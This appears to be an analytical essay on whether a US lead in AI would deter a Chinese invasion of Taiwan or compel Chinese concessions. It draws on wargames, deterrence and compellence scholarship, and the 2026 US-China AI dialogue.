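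An American ability to sink landing craft would do little to deter customs inspections, because the United States would have to fire first on what China called law enforcement. Inspections, like hacking, are also harder to deter because they take few resources. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, notes that such an attack may be worth attempting even at poor odds. A week of inspections would require far less than an invasion. Anyone who claims that an AI lead protects Taiwan should therefore specify which of these acts it would prevent.

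### A numerical example

A simple calculation can show how much a defence must improve to deter an attack. Suppose, in arbitrary units, a successful attack is worth 100 to the attacker, a failed one is worth −60, and holding back is worth 0. If the attacker thinks it has a 60% chance of success, attacking is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36, so it attacks.

Now suppose AI-enabled defences cut the chance of success to 30%. Attacking is then worth 0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 60 = −12, so the attacker holds back. The attacker breaks even at a 37.5% chance of success. Defences that cut the chance only from 60% to 40% would save many lives in a war but would not prevent it, so an AI lead can make an invasion much harder without deterring it.

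A threat of punishment raises the losses an attacker expects without changing its chance of success. *Modeling Deterrence by Denial and by Punishment* (Nakao, 2019) builds a formal model on the difference between denial and punishment, in which denial disrupts the attacker's forces and punishment damages things its civilians value. In the example, with the chance of success still at 60%, the defender would have to threaten further losses of more than 36. If the attacker thought there was only a one-in-three chance that the defender would carry out the threat, the threatened losses would have to exceed 108. The more China doubts American will, therefore, the greater the punishment the United States has to threaten.

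The attacker's view of peace can matter just as much. Suppose the defences are in place and the chance of success is 30%, but the attacker comes to value holding back at −20. Attacking is still worth −12, a smaller expected loss than holding back, so it attacks. To restore deterrence, the defender would have to push the chance of success below 25% or make holding back look less bad.

Japan in 1941 is the usual example of such desperation. Mazarr and colleagues add the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, when Soviet leaders played down the risks of invading because they were preoccupied with the danger of losing a communist ally. Mazarr and colleagues conclude that aggressors act more often out of desperation than opportunism. Chinese leaders might see less value in holding back if they thought Taiwan was slipping away for good, or that China would be weaker later (the motive for preventive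 war). An AI lead could therefore make an invasion less likely to succeed but also make waiting look worse.

Real governments do not decide like this. Mazarr and colleagues found that leaders usually drift towards war over months or years, and that participants often cannot say afterwards when they made the choice. No one in Beijing or Washington knows the true chance that an attack would succeed, and deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe that chance to be.

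### What decides an invasion

The best-known public estimate of those odds comes from CSIS's *The First Battle of the Next War*, which Mark Cancian, Matthew Cancian and Eric Heginbotham published in January 2023. They modelled a Chinese amphibious invasion in 2026 and played it 24 times. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* describes the method. Teams of experts played China, Taiwan, Japan and the United States. Each turn covered three and a half days, and most games covered three or four weeks. Fixed rules decided each battle. The designers based them partly on comparable past operations and partly on estimates of how likely a given weapon was to destroy a given target. They played their base scenario three times and varied the assumptions in the other games.

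In most of the games, Taiwan, the United States and Japan defeated the invasion and Taiwan kept its autonomy. The winners lost dozens of ships, hundreds of aircraft and tens of thousands of troops, and Taiwan's economy was devastated. China also lost heavily, and the designers thought its defeat might endanger the Communist Party's rule.

The outcome depended largely on whether China's amphibious fleet survived. If it could keep landing fresh troops, they would overwhelm Taiwan, possibly in less than ten weeks. According to Task & Purpose's *War game shows just how brutal China's battle for Taiwan would be*, long-range missiles and submarines worked well against the invasion, while Chinese missiles heavily damaged air bases in Japan. American forces also quickly used up their long-range precision-guided munitions, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported.

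If Chinese leaders put their chances as low as the CSIS results suggest, they may already be below the 37.5% threshold in the example without any American AI lead. But the designers chose the scenarios to explore different assumptions, so the share of games that China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war. The results also depend heavily on American willingness to fight. The South China Morning Post highlighted the designers' warning that there would be no "Ukraine model", in which the United States sends weapons but no troops. American forces would have to fight directly and quickly, so a Chinese leader who doubted that they would come could accept the results and still order an invasion.

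A more recent wargame supports the opposite conclusion. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* reports on an exercise by the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, whose findings were published in April 2026. About 60 participants, including airmen, industry officials and allies, compared different mixes of aircraft. The institute concluded that an air force on its present modernisation path could not repel an invasion in 2035. The institute belongs to an association that promotes American air power, so it could be expected to favour more aircraft. But its scenario is set nine years after the CSIS one, so both findings could be right. If they are, the military balance is worsening, and an AI lead would have to offset that decline before it could improve on today's balance.

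### From a better model to fewer ships

Since so much depends on the fleet, an AI lead would affect an invasion mainly by changing how many transport ships fail to cross the strait or to return for another load. A better model cannot sink ships on its own, so someone still has to find them, get weapons within range, and keep firing after the first week. The work divides roughly as follows.

| Step | What a better model can speed up | What still depends on factories or time |
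|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Picking ships out of satellite and radar data and matching weapons to them | Satellites, radars and data links that survive the opening attacks |
| Drones | Recognising ships, steering without a radio link, coordinating a swarm | Motors, batteries and warheads, with stocks in place before the war |
| Undersea sensing | Separating the sound of a submarine from the noise of the sea | Sensors on the seabed, ships to lay them, and recordings from those waters |
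| Cyber defence | Finding and repairing flaws in software | New equipment for old ports, power stations and bases |
| Munitions | Design work, and wasting fewer missiles on decoys | Rocket motors, explosives and skilled workers |
| Production | Planning, scheduling and quality control | New plants and new suppliers |
| Training | Simulated opponents and quicker lessons from exercises | Practice at sea, and commanders who trust the system |

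Anthropic and Fearon disagree about how quickly a model becomes a military advantage. Anthropic expects that when a model reaches a new level in autonomous targeting, finding software flaws or coordinating swarms, the government that controls it can field the result in "weeks, not years". Fearon expects delays almost every time, because people have to engineer, produce and practise with a new capability before they can use it. He suspects the greatest military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on political and organisational ability than on the AI.

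Separating software from equipment resolves much of this disagreement. All three of Anthropic's examples are software. A navy that already has 10,000 suitable drones might well give them better guidance within weeks, but a navy without them has to build them first. A lead in AI models is therefore worth most to the side that already has the equipment, and buying drones and missiles in advance may do as much for deterrence as another few months of lead.

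Suppose, for example, that one anti-ship missile in four hits its target, so that 400 missiles produce 100 hits. If an AI model improved targeting enough to raise the rate to one in two, the same stock would produce 200 hits, as many as 800 missiles would have produced before. Once the navy had fired all 400, however, better targeting would not help until the factories delivered more.

Slow production can also cancel a lead. The democracy with an 18-month lead might use its best model to design a new drone today, but need 36 months to manufacture it in large numbers. Its rival would get an equivalent design 18 months from now. If the rival's factories needed only 18 months, both countries would have the drone in large numbers in three years. This is a serious possibility with China, which makes most of the world's small drones. China's armed forces are also trying to apply the software they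 have, and Anthropic notes that they are buying commercial Chinese AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

Deterrence also depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Fearon guesses that it will favour defenders if both sides have it, because attackers have to cross open ground, where they are exposed to better surveillance and more accurate fire. An invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait would be at least as exposed. If he is right, Taiwan would gain from AI even if China had equally good systems, and the case for superiority would be weaker than the case for equipping Taiwan well.

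He also warns that if China got better targeting first, it might disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack. He thinks those forces are already too exposed to Chinese missiles, and he recommends submarines, bombers and mobile launchers that are hard to find. The risk is a good reason for the United States not to fall behind, but the protection comes mainly from moving and hiding the launchers, which it can do with or without a better model.

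### Games that include AI

Analysts have begun to use AI in these exercises, in different roles. In January 2026 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, used AI to simulate a long war with China, and argued that the United States was unprepared and that its weakness encouraged Beijing (Allen 2026, *AI Wargame Points to Catastrophe for US*). The AI was a research tool here, so the results are not evidence of what an AI lead would contribute to the fighting.

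In an earlier exercise, George Mason University's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), an AI system acted as a national security council in a simulated Taiwan crisis. It offered a broad range of responses, including some the human players would have adopted if they had thought of them. It also failed to answer specific questions, and the organisers doubted that anyone could rely on it without regular human intervention. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this doubt may be out of date. The players representing China still chose to attack the outlying islands of Kinmen and Matsu in preparation for an invasion.

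In July 2026 CSIS hosted a war game for American lawmakers about a Taiwan crisis. In the game, Chinese hackers used AI to disrupt American ports, railways and airports, according to ThreatCluster's *AI-Enabled Cyberattacks Simulated in Taiwan Crisis War Game* (2026), an automated summary of a report by the news site Nextgov. AI could plausibly affect an invasion this way without sinking a ship, because a blocked port would delay American forces that have to fight early.

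Lawmakers also heard a briefing on Anthropic's Mythos model, and ThreatCluster reports concerns that China was only three to five months behind in cyber capabilities. If so, the cyber lead is shorter than the six and a half months that 80,000 Hours gives for models in general, and American railways and ports would have little time to make repairs.

A direct test of the claim about deterrence would need a different design. The organisers would give the American side a six-month lead in AI models in some games and an 18-month lead in others, hold the stocks of missiles and drones constant, and count how many transports got through. They would then have to find out whether players acting as Chinese leaders still chose to invade after learning the results.

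### Capabilities that work only in secret

Those players would need to know what the American side could do, and real Chinese leaders often would not. Brendan Green and Austin Long, two American scholars of military secrecy, study clandestine capabilities, which the Saltzman Institute's *The Role of Clandestine Capabilities in Deterrence* defines as military assets that depend on secrecy to be effective. A state that reveals such a capability allows its rival to take countermeasures, but if the state conceals it, the rival will be, in the words of *Conceal or Reveal?*, "unaware of, and unimpressed by, the real balance of power". Long (2016) compares the problem to the Doomsday Machine in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which could have deterred an attack on the Soviet Union if the Soviets had not kept it secret.

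Cyber weapons are an especially clear case. Suppose that an American model finds a flaw in the software that the Chinese navy uses to load its transports. If American officials even hint at the flaw, Chinese engineers will look for it and repair it. If they keep quiet, Chinese planners will assume that the ships will load on time, so the flaw won't deter them from invading, though it might help to defeat the invasion.

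Most earlier scholars thought that states had little reason to reveal secret capabilities. Green and Long, in *Conceal or Reveal?*, use American efforts to track Soviet submarines during the Cold War to argue that this view is too simple for a long peacetime competition. A state is more likely to reveal a capability if it could duplicate it, since it then loses less if the rival responds, or if the rival may be unable to counter it. An AI model that can find new software flaws is a better candidate for revealing than a single flaw, because China can repair the flaws the model has already found but cannot be sure what it will find next.

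This suggests that a state could use a cyber lead for deterrence by advertising the model and keeping quiet about the flaws. Holmes similarly advises disclosing enough about weapons to convince others of what the armed forces can do, while hiding the technical details. Anthropic did something like this when it announced what Mythos could do but gave the model only to selected partners. A Chinese cybersecurity analyst quoted by Anthropic said that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The remark shows that people in China noticed, but one remark chosen by the company that makes the model is not much evidence of what Chinese leaders believe.

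The message loses force over time, however. China can develop a similar model and use it to look for flaws in its own systems and repair them before anyone exploits them. If China is only a few months behind, the advantage may last only that long. An announcement may also lead China to disconnect its most important military systems from outside networks, which would protect them against undiscovered flaws.

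Fearon describes a kind of deterrence that does not require anyone to reveal a particular weapon. If commanders suspect that hackers have entered their systems, they cannot be confident that a complex operation will work, and when something fails they will not know whether an enemy or a fault caused it. An invasion across the sea is among the most complex military operations. Fearon thinks these doubts could slightly favour peace if both sides had them. But American and Taiwanese commanders would have them too, and he adds that a side with much better cyber capabilities could use that advantage to help its own attack. A large lead may therefore be less stabilising here than rough equality.

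Secrecy also has military drawbacks. Holmes observes that crews who cannot practise openly with a weapon may use it badly in war, and that a weapon nobody has tested realistically might not work at all. Appearances can also mislead. He cites the strategist Edward Luttwak's comparison of Cold War warships, in which Soviet ships looked formidable because they carried their missiles and antennas on deck, while better American ships looked weak because they kept their missiles inside the hull. Scores on AI tests may mislead in a similar way, since anyone can see them but they are little help in predicting what would happen in the strait.

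Drones and missiles are easier to use as a deterrent because the United States and Taiwan can show them in exercises, and China cannot remove the threat with a software update. Building defences against them takes time and money. An AI lead therefore deters best when it is applied to forces that China can see and cannot quickly counter. In a crisis, however, a state may have reason to reveal a capability it had kept secret. CSIS's *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, which covers AI-powered systems among others, identifies three situations in which a state might do this: as a substitute for military action, to reduce the danger in a contest of nerves, or to make up for weakness on the battlefield.

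### Assurances and military strength

Visible forces can frighten a rival as well as deter it. In the numerical example, the attacker went to war against strong defences because it had come to think that holding back was worse. Glaser, Weiss and Christensen (2023), in *Taiwan and the True Sources of Deterrence*, argue that the United States has neglected this risk. A threat has to be conditional as well as credible. If Beijing thinks that the United States will help Taiwan to separate permanently whatever Beijing does, it gains nothing by waiting.

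Glaser and colleagues therefore want the United States to assure China that it is not trying to settle Taiwan's status in advance. They argue that deterrence will fail if Beijing does not believe American assurances, and that it serves American interests for China to remain hopeful of resolving its differences with Taiwan some day. Alongside these assurances, they support a "porcupine strategy", in which Taiwan stocks up on coastal and air defence weapons and trains a civil defence force, and they want American forces in the region to be stronger and more dispersed.

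Kuo, Hunzeker and Christopher (2024), in *Scared Strait*, reply that this argument is wrong about China. They agree that deterrence needs assurances as well as threats, but deny that China and Taiwan are in a security dilemma, in which each side's defensive preparations alarm the other and leave both less safe. They argue that China wants political control of Taiwan and that its intentions under Xi Jinping are clear. In their view, concessions to such a state invite further aggression, so Taiwan needs clear red lines and a credible threat of unacceptable pain.

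Kuo and colleagues think Taiwan can do little to change how much China values holding back, so it must focus on China's odds of success and the losses China would suffer by attacking. Glaser and colleagues think this value depends partly on what Washington and Taipei say and do. Assurances help a great deal if Xi would wait indefinitely as long as unification remained possible, but very little if he has already decided to take Taiwan when he can. Outsiders cannot observe which is true, and the answer may change with events in Taiwan or a new Chinese leader.

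Mazarr and colleagues partly support both sides. They find that unclear commitments invite opportunistic attacks, which favours clear red lines, but also that threatened and desperate states are harder to deter, which favours assurance. They recommend a "firm but flexible" approach that leaves the opponent a way out, and warn that it is extremely difficult to deter a major power while restraining an ally from provoking it. An American AI lead could make this harder if politicians in Taipei took it as a guarantee and moved closer to formal independence.

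The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* goes much further with assurance. It proposes that, after gradual preparation, the American president should state that the United States will not go to war with China over Taiwan but will support the island in every other way. This would calm some Chinese fears, but if CSIS is right that an effective defence needs American forces to fight, it would also raise China's chance of success. The proposal makes sense only if one thinks the American commitment is already losing credibility, or that a war between nuclear powers would be worse than the loss of Taiwan.

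Kuo and colleagues concede that China and the United States, unlike China and Taiwan, may be trapped in the vicious cycle of a security dilemma. This is especially important for an AI lead, because the lead would belong to the United States and would affect far more than Taiwan. Even people who want Taiwan to concentrate on showing strength could therefore accept that Washington should explain what its AI is for.

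Some uses of AI would also be easier to reassure China about than others. Short-range drones and coastal missiles in Taiwan would threaten an invasion fleet but could do little to China if it did not attack. A cyber weapon that could shut down China's military communications would also help against an invasion, but China would have reason to fear it whether or not it attacked, particularly if its nuclear forces used the same networks. Mazarr and colleagues similarly suggest that ground forces can strengthen deterrence with less risk of provocation than long-range strike weapons.

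## Compelling an autocracy to make concessions

An AI lead that deters an invasion of Taiwan does not require China's leaders to change their conduct. Anthropic and Amodei also expect a lead to win concessions on AI rules, trade and eventually repression, and Beijing would have to act differently to make them. The democracy with the 18-month lead also needs its rival to change its conduct when it wants inspectors inside the rival's largest data centres.

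Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* that a deterrent threat leaves the first move to the opponent, whereas a compellent threat usually requires the coercer to start something and stop only when the opponent complies. For example, the democracy might cut off the rival's companies from computing power they rent abroad and promise to restore it when the inspectors arrive. It also has to set a deadline the rival can meet, since one week would be too short even for a willing government.

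*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) found that compellent threats rarely carry an explicit deadline, often because leaders want to keep their options open. But a threat that relies on an AI lead has to succeed before the rival catches up. A rival that expects to have an equivalent system in 18 months can drag out the talks until the advantage behind the threat is gone.

### Is compellence harder than deterrence?

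Most scholars think compellence is harder than deterrence, and Sechser collects their reasons. Schelling argued that a compellent threat is less believable because the coercer has to act first and can still avoid a fight by doing nothing. Barry Posen argued that giving in to a compellent threat invites more demands, unlike heeding a deterrent one. Robert Art thought compellence arouses more passion because it visibly humiliates the target. Psychologists add that people resist a loss more strongly than they pursue an equal gain.

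Humiliation could matter a great deal with China. China was the target of 24 threats in Sechser's data, more than any other country, largely because of Japan's demands in the 1930s. The Communist Party presents itself as having ended such treatment, so accepting an American ultimatum would be especially awkward for it.

The claim that compellence succeeds less often than deterrence is less secure than its popularity suggests. Successful deterrence often leaves no event for historians to count, whereas a successful demand leaves a record. States may also use compellence on harder problems, which would partly explain a lower success rate. The political scientists Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein raised a more basic difficulty in 1989, arguing that many threats in a well-known collection of deterrence cases could just as well count as compellence.

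### The baseline problem

Taiwan was one of Lebow and Stein's examples. American officials saw their threats against China in the 1950s as deterrence, because they wanted to prevent an attack on the island. Lebow and Stein argued that Beijing saw the same threats as compellence, because they forced China to accept an unnatural division of its territory. The two governments disagreed about whether the baseline was Taiwan's existing separation, which the United States was protecting, or a rightfully united China, which the United States was making Beijing give up.

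Sechser deals with this by looking only at material facts. In his dataset, a compellent threat must demand a change in who physically holds something or in a policy already in force, regardless of who is in the right. He therefore excludes Zhou Enlai's 1950 warning that American troops should not cross into North Korea, because they had not yet crossed. The same rule excludes the 1996 dispute in which Greece and Turkey took turns planting flags on an islet and telling the other side to drop its claim. The rule makes the count consistent, but the target may still reject the coercer's view of the baseline.

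Rewards depend on the baseline as well. World Politics Review's *The Changing Nature of Coercive Power* quotes Schelling's remark that the difference between a threat and a promise "sometimes depends on where the baseline is located", and adds that once people expect a payment, withholding it looks like a punishment. Chinese companies could buy the best American chips until the export controls of October 2022. An American negotiator who offers to sell them again may think of this as a reward, while a Chinese negotiator who remembers 2021 may see it as the end of a punishment and feel that China owes nothing for it.

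The baseline also changes over time. A demand that China open its data centres is compellent today. If China accepted inspectors and they stayed for ten years, an American threat to punish anyone who expelled them would be deterrent. A coercer therefore has to succeed at compellence, the harder task, only once, provided the new arrangement lasts.

### The record of compellent threats

Sechser's dataset contains 210 episodes between 1918 and 2001 in which one state explicitly demanded a material change from another and threatened military force if it refused. Sechser leaves out threats made during a war, threats against rebels and terrorists, and vague pressure with no stated demand. Several demands backed by a single threat count as one episode. He counts a threat as successful only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand. The threat against Iraq over its occupation of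 Kuwait failed by this standard, because Saddam Hussein rejected the demand and the coalition then removed his army by force in 1991.

Targets complied fully in 87 of the 210 episodes, or 41.4%. The rate varies a good deal with the circumstances.

| Threats in Sechser's dataset | Number | Full compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Challenger spent more on its military than the target | 163 | 36.2% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 59.6% |
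| Challenger had a nuclear advantage | 33 | 18.2% |
| Challenger had no nuclear advantage | 177 | 45.8% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres | 162 | 50.0% |
| Challenger did neither | 48 | 12.5% |
| Challenger was a democracy | 65 | 40.0% |
| Challenger was not a democracy | 145 | 42.1% |

The surprising figures are those on spending and nuclear weapons, which count against the view that superiority produces concessions. Sechser contrasts them with studies of deterrence, several of which found that stronger defenders do better. The figures on mobilisation suggest that a threat works better when the target can see preparations behind it. If so, a lead in cyber weapons would be less useful for compellence, because a state can hardly demonstrate such weapons without making them less effective.

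These comparisons don't show that strength causes failure because, as Sechser himself notes, they don't allow for other differences between the cases. A powerful state may get the easy concessions without threatening anyone, leaving only the hard cases for explicit threats. A weak state has to care intensely about an issue before it threatens a stronger one, while a strong state can threaten over matters it barely cares about, and the target may guess that it will lose interest. Borghard (2021) disputes the assumption that gives her paper its title, *Strategies of Coercion are Effective*, arguing that American coercion often fails because Washington overlooks how much more the other side cares. She recommends saving coercive threats for important interests and investing more in deterrence.

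Art and Patrick Cronin were similarly pessimistic in *The United States and Coercive Diplomacy* (2003), which found that American attempts at coercive diplomacy after the Cold War had failed more often than they succeeded. Its case studies, which include Haiti, Bosnia, North Korea and Iraq, examine each episode more closely than a dataset can, but a handful of American crises is weak evidence about other countries or periods.

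The nuclear results are in dispute. Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann analyzed the same dataset in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013) and found that nuclear states were no more likely than others to succeed at compellence, even after accounting for the possibility that they choose different confrontations. They argue that a compellent threat works best when the challenger could seize what it wants or punish the target with few bad consequences for itself, and that nuclear weapons are poorly suited to both.

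Matthew Kroenig's *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published the same year, supports the opposite view. He examined 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. He reasoned that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war will run a greater risk of one. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal had also found in 2009 that states with a nuclear advantage tend to win crises.

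Much of the conflict between Kroenig's findings and Sechser and Fuhrmann's comes from what they count. Kroenig can count a crisis as a win when a state only keeps what it already has, which is deterrence, while Sechser and Fuhrmann count only demands for change. Kroenig's cases are more like the United States and China because both sides have nuclear weapons. Sechser and Fuhrmann's cases address more directly whether superiority produces concessions, but great powers seldom threaten each other in their data (only 20 of Sechser's 242 pairs of challenger and target consist of two major powers).

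An AI lead might also compel concessions better than a nuclear arsenal. The United States could withhold chips or disrupt a port at far less risk to itself than in a nuclear exchange, so it would come closer to meeting the condition that punishment do little harm to the country imposing it. It still could not seize what it wants, because a foreign government's cooperation with inspectors can't be taken by force.

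American leverage from AI is also more likely to be economic than military, and Sechser's data do not cover economic threats. Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues, whose *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007) is the standard count of economic sanctions, judged them at least partly successful in about a third of 204 episodes and in about half of those with modest aims. Other scholars think even these rates are too high.

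### Goliath's Curse

*Goliath's Curse* (Sechser 2010) argues that strong states can fail to win concessions because the target worries about the next demand. In its bargaining model, a state that gives in acquires a reputation for giving in.

Suppose the target would lose 10 by conceding and 15 by resisting, so it concedes. If it also believes there is a 0.6 probability that conceding will bring a second, equal demand, which it would have to accept too, its expected loss from conceding rises to 10 + 0.6 × 10 = 16. It then resists, although neither the original demand nor the threat has changed. It would concede only if it put the probability of a second demand below 0.5.

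Greater strength doesn't necessarily help the challenger. The challenger might build up its forces until the target would lose 17 by resisting. But if the build-up convinces the target that a second demand is 80% likely, the target expects to lose 18 by conceding, so it still resists.

The challenger could solve the problem by offering a side payment or asking for less. A side payment worth 2 reduces the target's loss from conceding from 16 to 14. A demand worth 9 to the target instead of 10, with a follow-up of the same size, reduces it to 14.4. Either would be enough. *Goliath's Curse* has to explain why strong states do not do this routinely, and Sechser's answer is that strength makes it harder for them to judge how much the target values its reputation. A challenger that knew only the figures 10 and 15 would expect the target to give in and see no reason to improve its offer. Sechser's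 *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* treats the temptation to ask for more as a trade-off, since a larger demand also brings a greater risk of war.

China could read the second demand in Amodei's 2024 essay, where the process that begins with a democratic lead ends with adversaries giving up the competition. Chinese officials asked to admit inspectors could reasonably see inspection as a step towards that. They would have more reason to think so if they believed, as Amodei suspects, that a lead in AI grows over time, because the Americans would then be even stronger when they made the second demand.

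A temporary lead could make concessions less dangerous for China. If Chinese leaders were confident of catching up within 18 months, they would expect the United States to be in a weaker position to make a second demand. But they could also stall more easily. Compellence is therefore most likely to work if the lead is large but clearly short-lived and China can meet the demand quickly, whereas Anthropic hopes for a more durable lead.

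### Promises that the target can believe

In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021) treat assurance as being as necessary to coercion as the threat, and note that scholars have only recently begun to give it the attention it deserves.

Threats and assurances can conflict. Reid Pauly calls this the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion* (2025), which studies efforts to make South Africa, Iraq, Libya and Iran give up nuclear programmes. A coercer makes its threat more believable by massing forces, passing laws and denouncing the target's leaders in public. The same steps make the coercer look determined to punish the target even if it complies. Pauly thinks this helps explain why strong states get their way in only about a third of their attempts at coercion.

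The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 shows one way to win concessions from an autocracy, which is to offer it something along with the threat. Robert Kennedy delivered the most explicit American threat to the Soviet ambassador in private. President Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Keeping the withdrawal secret made the bargain less embarrassing for Washington. The American demand was also narrow, and American aircraft could check compliance by photographing the Soviet missiles as they left Cuba.

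An AI bargain would lack some of these advantages. A government cannot give back its knowledge of how to train a model the way it can ship a missile home, and aerial photographs cannot confirm that it has deleted a model. The inspectors in the example would have to learn enough to verify compliance, but not enough to help the Americans find targets for sabotage or improve American models. China could concede in stages, opening one data centre, receiving some chips, and then opening another. Each side would then risk little at a time, but the exchange would use up months of the lead.

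### Which concessions are easiest to obtain?

The essays mention several kinds of concession, some far harder to obtain than others. Ordinary trade terms are the easiest because both sides gain from them, Beijing can present a purchase of soybeans as a bargain rather than a surrender, and a deal keeps about half its value if Beijing buys only half of what it promised. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* points out that the Board of Trade the two governments set up in May 2026 appears to cover "non-sensitive goods" and to leave out advanced chips, AI and export controls. Negotiators seem to have reached agreement partly by avoiding the subjects where an AI lead would matter.

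Rules on AI safety come next, and they vary widely. China loses little by sharing methods for testing models or keeping an emergency hotline open, and it gains some protection against accidents. A limit on the size of the models anyone may train is far more demanding, because the country in second place might have to stay there. Such a limit also requires inspections, and Chinese officials have to consider what else the inspectors would see.

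Limits on repression are even harder to compel. The party uses AI surveillance to find and break up opposition, so promising to stop would weaken its hold on power. Outside pressure matters less when leaders believe that complying could bring them down.

Amodei's final bargain, in which autocracies give up competing, is the hardest to obtain. In the terms of Sechser's model, it requires a state to give up more in its first concession and leaves it without the means to resist a second demand. If China stopped developing advanced AI, it would depend on the goodwill of the countries that had made it stop.

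Demands that endanger a regime are hard to enforce because the usual remedies for a failed threat don't work. A side payment is worthless to leaders who expect to lose office before they can enjoy it. They may also prefer a war they might survive to a concession they think will finish them. Assurances are weak because the promise not to topple the regime comes from governments that openly want it gone. Libya's ruler Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later a Western air campaign helped rebels overthrow him.

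Such demands sometimes succeed. Sechser's successful cases include the American threat that removed the Trujillo regime in the Dominican Republic in 1961 and another against Haiti in the 1990s. Both countries were small neighbours of the United States, and their rulers could go into exile. The Chinese Communist Party, with about 100 million members, does not have that option.

Chinese officials may also see a threat to the regime in proposals that Americans regard as technical. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow took more than a decade after the Cuban crisis to build nuclear coordination. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union". This is a single anecdote, but it suggests why Americans should be careful about citing Cold War arms control as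 a model.

### A threat of throttling in exchange for a slowdown

*How to Make an AI Deal With China: Trade Throttling for Pacing* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026), published by Lawfare on 6 October, responds to calls from the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to slow the development of frontier AI. Salib and Goldstein think China will reject any pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. They want the United States to be ready to threaten "throttling", meaning measures that hold back Chinese AI, to encourage a mutual deal. The United States would forgo these measures, and in return the two countries would slow down together.

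Unlike Anthropic's claim about leverage, the proposal contains a demand (slow down), a threat (throttling) and a reason to comply beyond fear, since the Americans would accept restraint too. The promise that China would not be stuck in second place also addresses Goliath's Curse, because a China that is allowed to catch up will be better able to refuse a second demand.

The terms would need care, however, because an equal slowdown would lengthen the lead. If both countries halved their speed, the 18-month lead would become 36 months, and Chinese negotiators would notice. A common ceiling would treat China better. The leading country would stop at an agreed level of capability, and the rival would reach it 18 months later. But the United States would then give up its lead, which many supporters of export controls would refuse to accept.

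The United States is already slowing Chinese AI through its chip controls, so a threat to do so adds pressure only if Washington has harsher measures available or is willing to lift the present ones. On 16 November 2026 it tightened the controls. According to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*, the new rule covers foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and requires licences for chip exports to five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. The immediate cause was a scandal over the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia and an alleged Chinese intelligence asset. China could not have avoided the rule by slowing its AI development, because nobody had offered it that choice.

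A president might also be unable to deliver the reward. GZERO Media expects Congress to add further export controls to the annual defence bill. If Chinese leaders think Congress will restrict chips whatever China does, a presidential promise to relax the controls will not persuade them to slow down.

### Did the American lead produce the AI dialogue?

The United States and China began official talks on AI in 2026, and the Trump administration has attributed them to the American lead. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the United States could hold "wholesome discussions" with China on AI "because we are in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). He did not think they would be having the same discussions if China were this far ahead. Anthropic published its claim about leverage in the same month, so the talks are a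 rare chance to compare the claim with events.

China's foreign ministry confirmed the plan for a formal dialogue a few days later (South China Morning Post, 2026). The first session took place in September as part of trade consultations that also covered tariffs, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that, after Xi visited Washington that month, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. (Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and uses it for the technology in general.) The two sides also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents.

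The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

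These results would count as compellence only if American pressure had made China give up something it wanted to keep. Such a sacrifice is hard to find. A warning channel requires China to give up almost nothing. Human control of military decisions builds on a November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that a human must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recalls. Xi himself also urged Trump to cooperate in keeping AI under human control, according to a report by the state news agency Xinhua cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

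The United States, the leading country, was also reluctant to accept AI rules more generally. In Shenzhen, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while Xi has called for international cooperation, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump's position changed the most clearly that autumn. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. By late November he was announcing joint guardrails. KJZZ links the timing to technology outages in the United States that had led him to replace his cyber director.

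Several other explanations, including a shared danger, fit the timing at least as well as the lead does. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* connects the May talks with Anthropic's Mythos model, which had exposed serious weaknesses in software. Bessent said the aim was to keep such models from criminals and other non-state groups, which Chinese banks have as much reason to worry about as American ones. The lead matters to this explanation only because an American company reached the capability first.

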